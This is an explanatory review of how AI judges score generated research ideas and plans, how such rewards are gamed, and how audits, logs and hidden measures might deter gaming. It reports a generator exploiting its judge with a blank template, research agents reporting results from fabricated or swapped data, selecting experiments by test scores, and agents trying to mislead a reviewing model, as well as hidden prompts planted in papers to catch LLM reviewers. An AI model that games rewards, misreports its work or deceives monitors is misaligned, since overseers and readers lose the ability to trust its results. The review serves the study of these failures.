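Nobody has written the papers that the generator proposes, so they have no citations to count. Tong and colleagues instead had GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro predict which of two proposed papers would be cited more, and took the majority vote. After training, the larger generator's ideas won 81.5 percent of comparisons against its ideas from before training, and 83.0 percent when the starting papers came from after the training period.

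This evaluation is close to circular, because the three models answered the same question the judge had answered during training. When Tong and colleagues trained the generator against a judge that had never seen citation data, it still won 73.0 and 70.5 percent of the two sets of comparisons, where two equally good generators would each win half. Most of the improvement therefore came from optimising against an ordinary language model's preferences, and the citation data added 8.5 and 12.5 points.

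The trained generator also won 54.2 percent of comparisons with ideas from GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The same three models voted, so one voter in every comparison was judging its own idea.

Tong and colleagues defend the vote by showing that it picks the more cited of two real papers 84.4 percent of the time. This is weaker support than it seems, because a real paper's abstract describes finished work and a proposed paper has no results yet. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) found that a paper's title and abstract predict its citations better than its hypothesis alone, though the hypothesis still beats chance. Some of what a judge learns to recognise in an abstract is therefore the result or the presentation. The presentation of a proposed paper also comes from a generator that has been searching for wording that wins the vote.

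Language models may also be poor substitutes for researchers. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained separate reward models on the ratings of three language models and two doctoral students, each of whom rated 2,000 ideas. The reward model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings ranked 91 percent of pairs in the same order as Gemini 3.7 Flash, but only 54 and 46 percent in the same order as the two students. Reward models trained on either student's ratings agreed with the other student on about 75 percent of pairs. Two students are a tiny sample, and a reward model trained on GPT-5.6 Terra's ratings agreed with them somewhat more often, on 67 and 62 percent of pairs. Still, the language models in a majority vote could agree almost unanimously about an idea that researchers would rank quite differently.

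Tong and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that a language model can predict from titles and abstracts which of two papers is cited more, at least when the gap in citations is wide. *ForeCite* (2025) supports this, using a different method to predict citation rates with a rank correlation of 0.826. But neither result shows that the generated ideas would be valuable, or even well cited. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the ideas experimentally, and suggest carrying some out.

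### Judging an idea against its goal

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, argue that a judge comparing whole abstracts will pick up surface cues, such as how authors phrase their results or how popular the topic is. They had a language model split each of about 100,000 computer science papers into a research goal and an idea for reaching it, leaving out the results. They then sorted the papers into five classes by citations per year, with about 0.3 or fewer in the lowest class and 40 or more in the highest.

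The reward model predicts the class from the goal and the idea. It was right 48.0 percent of the time, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5 and about 20 percent for guessing. 90.6 percent of its predictions were within one class of the right answer. The generator then wrote several ideas for the same goal and got a higher reward for ideas with a higher predicted class.

Giving the generator a fixed goal should make it harder for it to raise its score by switching to a busier topic. Tong and colleagues told their generator that it could move to other tasks and fields. However, each paper in the newer dataset supplies only one goal and one idea, so the reward model rarely, if ever, learns from two ideas for the same goal that had different levels of success. Citations per year also depend heavily on the field, so the reward model could do well by recognising goals in busy fields and still be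 bad at choosing between two ideas for the same goal, which is what the generator needs it to do.

Kale and colleagues took two steps to guard against circularity. They trained the reward model and the generator on separate sets of papers, so that the generator couldn't benefit from papers the reward model had memorised. They also had three other language models compare each generated idea with the idea that researchers had actually published for the same goal.

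| Ideas judged impactful relative to the published one | Before training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 19.9% |
| Majority of the three | 30.7% | 51.7% |

All three evaluators preferred the trained generator, which is better evidence than a score from the reward model. But they disagreed widely about how good its ideas were, and the newest evaluator was by far the harshest. The evaluation is also only partly independent of opinion. Kale and colleagues compared generated ideas with published ones and gave more weight to wins against highly cited ideas, but a language model still decided which idea won.

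### Grading plans against a rubric

Training doesn't need citations if people choose the question and the AI system only has to plan the research. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a language model extract a research goal from each published paper, along with a rubric of ten things a good plan should include. One goal was to improve the documentation that language models use when they work with software tools. Its rubric required the process to be fully automated and to work with various models.

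A copy of the original model, which didn't change during training, graded each plan. It could see the rubric, but the model writing the plan could not. A rubric item counted only if the relevant part of the plan also met seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort. The reward was

(rubric items satisfied ÷ total items) − 1 if the plan was too long or in the wrong format

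A plan that satisfied seven of ten rubric items would score 0.7, or −0.3 if it ran over 750 words. Goel and colleagues added the word limit because early plans had grown much longer, which made them more likely to mention something on the rubric.

They then ran a more labor-intensive check than either citation study had. Twenty-five machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70 percent of comparisons, and its average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10.

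| Criterion | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Would lead to better outcomes | 73.4% |
| Sound experiments | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

The experts also judged 84 percent of the rubric items extracted by the language model to be at least necessary for a good plan. But a rubric taken from one paper can favour that paper's solution. For example, the rubric for the tool documentation required trial and error that imitates how people learn to use tools, which a good plan might not need.

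The grader also became less reliable as training continued. After about 120 steps, its scores kept rising but began to diverge from those of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect fooled the weaker grader. They used the version from step 100.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

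The experts in that study had to guess which plan would lead to better outcomes. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested how accurate such guesses are. Experts in an earlier study had rated AI-generated ideas for language-model research as more novel than human ones. Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each to carry out, 24 from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from human experts. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers, which 58 reviewers scored without knowing where the ideas had come from.

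| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

AI ideas scored higher than human ideas on all four measures before the work began, but lower on all four afterwards. The AI ideas' scores fell further on every measure, and these differences are statistically significant. The human ideas' final lead is not statistically significant when each idea is counted once. The study therefore shows that the initial ratings were too favorable to the AI ideas, but it doesn't establish which ideas were better.

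The first reviewers had often assumed that a method would work, but the second group could see whether it did and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that were hard to spot in a proposal. Some AI ideas had impressed reviewers because they included plans for studies with native speakers or experts. In six cases, the researchers replaced those studies with automatic evaluation to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the conclusions.

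Even within each group, ratings of the ideas were only weakly related to ratings of the finished papers. For the overall score, the correlation was −0.09 among AI ideas and 0.16 among human ideas. For excitement, it was −0.32 among AI ideas. With so few projects, none of these correlations can be distinguished from zero, but they don't support using early ratings as a reward.

All the ideas were about ways to prompt language models, and the AI system is now old. The leading models of late 2026 may have better ideas, or may just be better at writing proposals that reviewers like. Repeating the study would take a lot of work, since the original took about 4,400 hours of researchers' time before anyone reviewed a paper.

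Later tests have used less demanding substitutes. *HARPA* (2025) had an automated agent carry out proposals, and those written to be testable succeeded nearly twice as often as those from an earlier system (20 successes against 11). This measures whether an agent can complete the work, which matters, but an experiment can be easy to complete and still be pointless.

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) scored research ideas by whether other researchers later pursued them. A language model wrote 200 ideas using only papers from before June 2023, and a program searched for similar papers from the following 30 months. An idea scored higher if a matching paper was highly cited or appeared at a leading conference. Ideas based on specific earlier papers averaged 0.297, against 0.119 for ideas written from a topic name alone. An AI judge rated the two sets almost the same, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among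 the ideas based on specific papers, those the judge considered more novel tended to have lower *HindSight* scores (correlation −0.29).

Jiang concludes that AI judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. That may be right, but a truly original idea would also match no later paper, as Jiang partly concedes. The model's training data also ran until December 2023, six months into the period it was supposed to anticipate. One of the successes Jiang describes matched IP-Adapter, an image-generation paper that appeared in August 2023.

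### What a generator can learn to exploit

The clearest documented exploit comes from *Debate as Reward* (2026), in which a judge compared generated ideas with the abstract of a real paper. The generator learned to output a template with blanks where its explanation and answer should have gone. The judge filled in the blanks from the real abstract, found that the result matched, and gave full marks. The average reward stayed near zero for six rounds of training and approached its maximum by the eleventh. The researchers discovered the exploit only by reading the samples with perfect scores, and then changed the judge.

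Gu and colleagues tested for subtler problems by removing safeguards one at a time. Their full system penalises ideas that are unfaithful to earlier work, infeasible or incoherent, and it rewrites each idea in neutral language before scoring it. In 69 of 76 comparisons, GPT-5.6 Terra preferred the full system's ideas to those from a version without these penalties. This suggests that a generator rewarded for taste alone learns to produce bad ideas, although the judge was again a language model. The full system won 45 of 76 comparisons against a version without neutral rewriting. That result could be chance, so the evidence that polished wording inflates the reward model's scores is much weaker.

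A judge trained on citations is also vulnerable to invented results. In a real abstract, a strong result is usually evidence that the method worked, and such papers may well attract more citations. A generator can claim the same result without running an experiment. Kale and colleagues give an example in which the trained generator proposes a method for detecting faked faces and adds that it achieves state-of-the-art performance on two benchmarks, although nobody had run it. They report this idea as a success because of its technical detail, and the version from before training made no such claim. One example can't show how often this happens or whether the reward caused it.

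Length is another plausible shortcut. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) describes a study of 4.3 million papers in which papers with longer abstracts tended to be cited more in almost all journals. This may be because longer abstracts contain more information, but a judge could learn to prefer length itself. Tong and colleagues asked their generator for abstracts of moderate length, but the reward did not penalize other lengths.

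Fashionable topics are the most obvious thing for a generator to exploit, and the least well measured. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the judge correctly prefers a paper on training algorithms, partly because it expects that topic to stay relevant for longer. This is reasonable when predicting citations for existing papers, but as a reward it could teach a generator to attach every idea to a popular topic, as people do when they want citations. The topic-matched test shows only that the judge can also tell papers apart within a topic. Tong and colleagues could check whether the generator favors popular topics by counting the topics of its ideas before and after training, but they report no such count.

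Even a reward based on real experiments can make a model's ideas more alike. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) trained a model on the measured results of its own ideas. The average result improved but the best did not, because the model converged on simple ideas that worked reliably.

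## Ways to make a research score harder to game

One generator learned to submit a template full of blanks, and the researchers caught this only by reading its outputs. Submission limits, tests on unfamiliar tasks and lotteries reduce what anyone can gain from such tricks. Evaluators can also examine how the work was done, not just its score.

### Checking the process

A finished paper contains only the experiments its author chose to report. If a research agent runs fifty experiments and writes up the best one, the paper may look just like an honest report of a single experiment. The agent's code and logs, which record each step, would show the other forty-nine.

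In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for four kinds of failure in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run machine-learning projects and write papers about them. The systems had to work out the hidden rule for accepting or rejecting a string of coloured shapes, a task the researchers invented and the underlying models couldn't have seen in training.

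Each system chose 4 of 20 datasets in a test of whether it favoured easy ones. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list, regardless of difficulty, in 82 percent of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 made 47 percent of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it could see earlier methods' results, which are a rough guide to difficulty, and 18 percent when it couldn't.

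To detect training on the test data, researchers testing two AI research systems flipped 20 or 30 percent of the test labels at random, so a method that hadn't trained on those labels could hardly score much above 80 or 70 percent, respectively. Neither system trained on the test data. But in 4 of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies of 97 to 100 percent after replacing the data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, and it did not always mention this in its papers.

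The systems could also measure accuracy in two equally valid ways, and the researchers added noise that made one look worse. Neither system consistently reported the more flattering measure. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which measure the instructions listed first.

The most serious failure was that The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory used test results to choose which experiment to report, so in effect neither had a held-out test. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data, then reversed only the test ranking. The AI Scientist v2 had never picked the experiment with the worst training and validation results, but after the reversal it picked that one 49 percent of the time. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1 to 10 percent.

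Luo and colleagues then asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find these failures. For each kind of failure, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Projects classified correctly | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Training on test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
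| Choosing by test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The F1 score, which combines the share of failures found with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. Part of this gain comes from the study's design. The researchers planted some rare failures by editing the code and logs, so the papers may have contained no trace of them. But real failures can also leave no trace in a paper, so the comparison is still informative.

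Even with the logs and code, the model wrongly flagged 30 percent of sound projects. If one project in ten were flawed, then among 1,000 projects the model would flag about 78 of the 100 flawed ones and 270 of the 900 sound ones, so more than three quarters of its flags would be wrong. That is good enough for choosing which projects an expert should examine, but not for rejecting papers automatically. A newer model might do better.

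Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every paper an AI system produces. An agent's owner gives up little except secrecy, but somebody has to examine the records. An agent that expects inspection may also learn to keep signs of misconduct out of its logs. In eight attempts during the August 2026 experiment on alignment failures, agents tried to mislead the model reviewing their code. Human researchers rarely have a complete log. *Improving quality of preclinical academic research through auditing* points out that any laboratory can claim to randomise and blind its experiments, but others need a way to verify the claim.

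### Random audits and the size of the penalty

Inspecting every project closely would be expensive, so an evaluator could inspect a few at random and penalise any gaming it finds. Suppose gaming brings an author a gain *g*, the chance of detection is *p*, and an author whom the audit catches loses the gain and also pays a penalty *F*. The expected payoff from gaming is

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pF*

This is negative, and gaming doesn't pay, if

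*F* > *g*(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

To deter gaming, the penalty has to exceed the gain when the chance of detection is 50 percent, nine times the gain when it is 10 percent, and 99 times the gain when it is 1 percent.

The chance of detection is the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that the audit finds the problem. If a conference audited 10 percent of papers and its audits found 78 percent of the failures in them, the same share that the model with logs and code found, the chance of detection would be 7.8 percent and the penalty would have to be about 12 times the gain.

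Rejecting the paper is rarely enough to deter gaming, because it mostly removes the gain and the author can submit elsewhere. A larger penalty has to affect more than that one paper. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns that the conference collects the names of people who break its rules and may give them to other conferences and journals that ask.

Heavy penalties are hard to justify when audits make mistakes. If an honest author has a chance *q* of wrongful punishment, honesty has an expected cost of *qF*, and gaming is the worse choice only if

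*F* > *g*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*p* − *q*)

If auditors check 10 percent of papers and wrongly flag 30 percent of the sound ones they check, *q* is 3 percent. The penalty then has to be about 19 times the gain *g*, and honest authors lose more than half of *g* on average. As *q* approaches *p*, the required penalty grows without limit. Having an expert confirm each flag would lower *q* but make audits more expensive.

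Audits might also improve research by changing habits. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, simulated 100 competing laboratories. Laboratories that put less effort into each study published more but reported more false positives, and productive laboratories gave rise to new ones that inherited their habits. Without audits, the rate of false positives rose from 5 percent to the maximum of 67 percent in almost every simulation. Auditing 1.35 percent of papers prevented this in 71 percent of simulations, and auditing 1.94 percent prevented it in 95 percent. The higher audit rate would cost about $169 per published paper, or $15.9 million a year for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

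These audits worked because the simulations assumed that each audited laboratory, along with the laboratories it came from or gave rise to, would try harder afterwards. Without that assumption, audits succeeded in only 0.4 percent of simulations. Closing laboratories made the audits less effective. At the 1.35 percent level, auditors closed about one in three of the laboratories they examined, and the success rate was 71 percent. When they closed none, it rose to 90 percent. Audits also failed every time when laboratories started out with low effort, which Barnett and colleagues concede may be the real situation. They suggest a trial with five to ten laboratories, which could at least show how researchers respond.

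### When gaming looks like editing

Auditors can only punish what they can recognise. When ICML banned some of its reviewers from using language models, it hid an instruction in each paper to help detect violations. The instruction told any language model to include two phrases, chosen at random from a list of 170,000, in its review. People then checked every match. The method flagged 795 reviews, and the organisers put the chance of even one wrongful accusation at 1 in 10,000. But they admit that it may catch only the most careless reviewers, who give the whole paper to a chatbot and paste its answer into the form.

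Rewriting a paper to please an AI reviewer leaves no comparable sign, and Baumann and colleagues note that authors can do it without breaking any conference's policy. A rule against it would have to distinguish good revisions from bad ones, which might be hard even for experts who had both versions.

Detecting AI-written text doesn't solve this problem, as Hullman shows with a simple model in the blog post *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (2026). Suppose 40 percent of authors think and write for themselves, 40 percent leave both to AI, and 20 percent have their own ideas but let AI write them up. A nearly perfect detector flags the last two groups, so only two thirds of the flagged papers come from authors who left the thinking to AI.

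Whether to reject flagged papers depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If wrongly rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as letting an unacceptable one through, rejecting flagged papers does more good than harm only when more than two thirds of them are unacceptable. If authors who use AI to write up their own ideas grew from 20 to 25 percent of all authors, at the expense of those who write for themselves, the unacceptable share of flagged papers would fall to 62 percent. Rejecting on the flag alone would then do more harm than good, even though the detector would recognise AI text as accurately as before.

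NeurIPS avoided part of this difficulty by banning AI-written text itself from its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. It allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. NeurIPS (2026) reports that the organisers rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4 percent, mainly on the evidence of a commercial detector, and asked for proof that another 123 had followed the rule. The chairs acknowledge that responsible and irresponsible users of AI are "often indistinguishable".

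Authors who appealed had to provide a version history showing the paper before and after the AI edits, with evidence that the edits had added no substance. This applies log inspection to human authors. It shifts the burden of proof from reviewers to authors, including careful ones who didn't know they would need to keep old drafts. As such records become routine, dishonest authors may learn to fake them.

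### Several measures, secret measures and changing measures

Using several measures makes a research score harder to game if a trick that raises one measure doesn't raise the others. For example, trading citations doesn't help a researcher pass a check that their data are available. Using several measures also reduces the incentive to neglect work that a single measure would leave out. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives the example of a school judged only on reading and arithmetic, which is under pressure to drop science and art. Even a crude measure of those subjects would reduce that pressure.

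Using several measures offers weak protection when the same trick raises more than one of them, as citation trading could in Italy. Evaluators also have to protect each added measure from gaming, and researchers' goals become more confusing.

Evaluators can also choose at random which measures will count. Manheim argues that this makes gaming less rewarding on average. It does compared with a single known measure, but not compared with a fixed average of the same measures. Suppose a trick adds 10 points to one of two measures, and so 5 points to their average. If a coin toss decides which measure counts, the trick adds 10 points half the time, which is also 5 on average. The main advantage of the coin toss is that the evaluator has to carry out only one of the two assessments, which matters if each requires an expert to read the paper.

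Keeping a measure secret makes it harder to game, because people can't aim at a target they don't know. If they understand the general goal, their best strategy is to pursue it. Exams work this way, since students know the subject but not the questions. This protection weakens as people see who gets rewarded and infer what the evaluators measured, so Manheim considers secret measures most useful when evaluators use them once and then replace them.

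NeurIPS faced the objections to secrecy in 2026, when it hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers who gave the papers to chatbots. *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer found one of these instructions after converting a paper to another format. He at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors were trying to manipulate AI reviewers. He withdrew the rejection after finding a similar instruction in a second paper, but other reviewers may not have realised what had happened. Auer also objected that traps presuming bad faith damage the trust between reviewers and organisers.

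The organisers replied that discussing the instructions in detail would make them less effective. Nihar Shah, who led the similar effort at ICML, reported strong support from researchers tired of pasted-in reviews. ICML's method was public for almost the whole review period and still caught hundreds of people, so secrecy may matter less for catching careless rule-breakers than for catching determined ones.

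Secret scores are harder to defend than secret traps. An author with a low score can't tell what to improve and can't challenge errors in the data, and outsiders can't check whether the evaluators favoured their friends. Secrecy also conflicts with the Leiden Manifesto's principle that researchers should be able to check the data about them. These objections are much weaker for AI agents, because a developer can withhold a test from an agent without treating anyone unfairly, and can publish it once the work is over.

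Evaluators can also decide which measures count after the work is finished. Manheim suggests announcing a list of possible measures in advance and later dropping, or giving less weight to, any that people have gamed. A researcher who spent months trading citations might then find that citations no longer count. But an evaluator could also drop whichever measure hurts a favoured candidate, so Manheim recommends leaving the decision to an uninvolved third party. Dropping a measure also hurts people who did well on it honestly, and changing the measures each year makes scores hard to compare.

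Manheim supports these proposals with reasoning and examples, but reports no trial measuring how much they reduce gaming. The proposal that requires the fewest resources is to imagine how people will exploit a measure before introducing it.

### Limiting what the score decides

People game a score less when less depends on it. In June 2026 Hullman proposed separating "integrity filtering", which checks whether a paper is what it claims to be, from "epistemic filtering", which judges its scientific value. A paper fails an integrity check if it cites works that don't exist, or if the supplied code doesn't produce the reported results. A paper can pass these checks without being good. Epistemic filters use signs such as preregistration or robustness to rank or reject papers. In 23 recent papers on AI and scientific evaluation, Hullman found that researchers often blurred the two kinds of filtering.

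A simple integrity check can find serious problems. In *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, Shah (2026) searched for papers whose text described results as placeholders or left them blank. He lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and more than ten arXiv papers. The abstract of one arXiv paper reports that its method beat its rivals, with a 100 percent success rate on one test, but its table captions describe the numbers as a planning scenario. Shah cautions that such statements don't show whether AI was involved or whether anyone meant to mislead. An editor can still return these papers without judging their scientific value.

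Authors can game integrity checks too. They can delete the caption and leave the invented numbers, or supply a program that just prints the results table. But the easiest way to pass is often to do what the check requires, such as replacing an invented reference with a real one. Few good papers fail these checks. A robustness filter is riskier because good work may fail it, and authors may pass it by choosing safer questions.

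Hullman argues that any AI reviewer can be gamed. No fixed set of detectable signs identifies good science in every context, so using any such set to decide which work gets attention will reward some work for the wrong reasons. The signs can also conflict. Copernicus's model of the solar system was simpler than the Earth-centred one but at first less accurate, so a filter for accuracy would have rejected it.

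Hullman would instead require the makers of a review tool to state what each signal is supposed to reveal and how it should affect a decision. One of her examples is a tool that reanalyses a machine-learning result in many ways and reports how often it holds up. Its makers would have to say that the signal is meant to show whether the new method really beats older ones, and that a paper with a low figure should go to an expert, who might reject it. They would also have to say when the signal fails, for instance when the reanalyses don't all address the same question. They would have to warn that reviewers may mistake the figure for the probability that the claim is true, and that authors may abandon methods whose gains are uneven. Hullman suggests such a filter might have discouraged early work on language models.

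The value of a signal depends heavily on the decision it informs. Hullman tested this with a statistical model fitted to psychology studies. Knowing whether a result was statistically significant, or whether an exact replication had succeeded, helped with decisions that depended on the size of the effect relative to the noise, but not with decisions that depended only on whether the reported direction of the effect was right. A tool that offered either signal as a general measure of credibility would hide this difference.

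Baumann and colleagues take the stricter position that today's AI systems should not produce reviews at all, and that any future system must first preserve the diversity of reviewers' views and resist gaming. Even then, they want researchers to decide who is accountable for mistakes and how much human oversight to keep. They cite a survey in which 56 percent of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI reviews.

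Hullman replies that a ban on AI reviewers until they are ungameable would never end. That is a fair objection to demanding perfect resistance, but Baumann and colleagues require only that a system not be "trivially manipulable", a lower standard that researchers can test. For example, a conference could require that rewriting a paper without new evidence raises its score no more than chance would. A reviewer that fails such a test shouldn't influence acceptance, whatever its makers have written about its assumptions. Even after a reviewer passes, it would still need Hullman's kind of scrutiny, because authors will look for tricks that the test didn't include.

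Neither side can rely on human judgement to solve the problem. Hullman points to studies in which people relied too much on AI advice, especially when they lacked the time or expertise to check it. An overworked reviewer may treat a red flag beside a paper as a verdict. Banning AI reviews doesn't restore careful human review, since many reviewers already use language models without permission.

### Paying once the value is known

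A funder can avoid early proxies by paying for research after its value has become clear. A prize competition announces a goal and pays whoever reaches it. Retroactive funding rewards any finished work that has turned out to be useful, which suits open-ended research better because nobody has to describe the discovery in advance. A researcher who expects such a reward has less reason to chase early citations or reviewers' approval and more reason to do work that will last.

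Somebody still has to pay for the work before any reward arrives. Suppose a project costs $100,000 and has a 5 percent chance of proving important in twenty years. A reward for important work would have to be at least $2 million for the project to break even on average, or about $5.3 million if the money could have earned 5 percent a year elsewhere.

A researcher who paid for this one project would have a 95 percent chance of losing all of that money, while a university that supported a hundred independent projects of the same kind would have less than a 1 percent chance of having none succeed. Retroactive funding alone therefore favours large institutions and people with savings. Investors could take on the risk by paying researchers now in return for a share of any later reward. They would still have to predict which projects will succeed, perhaps with the same flawed scores, but they would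 lose their own money if they trusted a score that researchers had gamed.

Development impact bonds already divide risk in a similar way. Investors pay for a social programme, and a government or charity repays them if the programme reaches agreed targets. Manheim notes that these bonds need measures that are chosen in advance and can be assessed quickly when the bond falls due. A vaccination campaign can meet that condition much more easily than a theory whose uses may appear decades later.

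Delaying the reward also moves the gaming to the final judgement. Researchers may lobby the committee or exaggerate their part in a joint discovery, and a committee that counts citations after twenty years is still using a proxy. Manheim warns that people will stay away from a prize if they expect unfairness or corruption, and that delayed rewards may motivate less than immediate ones. Researchers must also be able to trust the promise of a reward, but a funder may change its priorities or close before the work proves its worth. Because these rewards pay for success but don't penalise harm, they can encourage projects that might do great good or great damage.

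Retroactive rewards work best as an addition to ordinary grants. A grant covers salaries and equipment while the value of the work is uncertain, and a later reward gives researchers a reason to care about more than the next evaluation. Developers who train research agents can't wait twenty years for a reward, so they will still need early scores.
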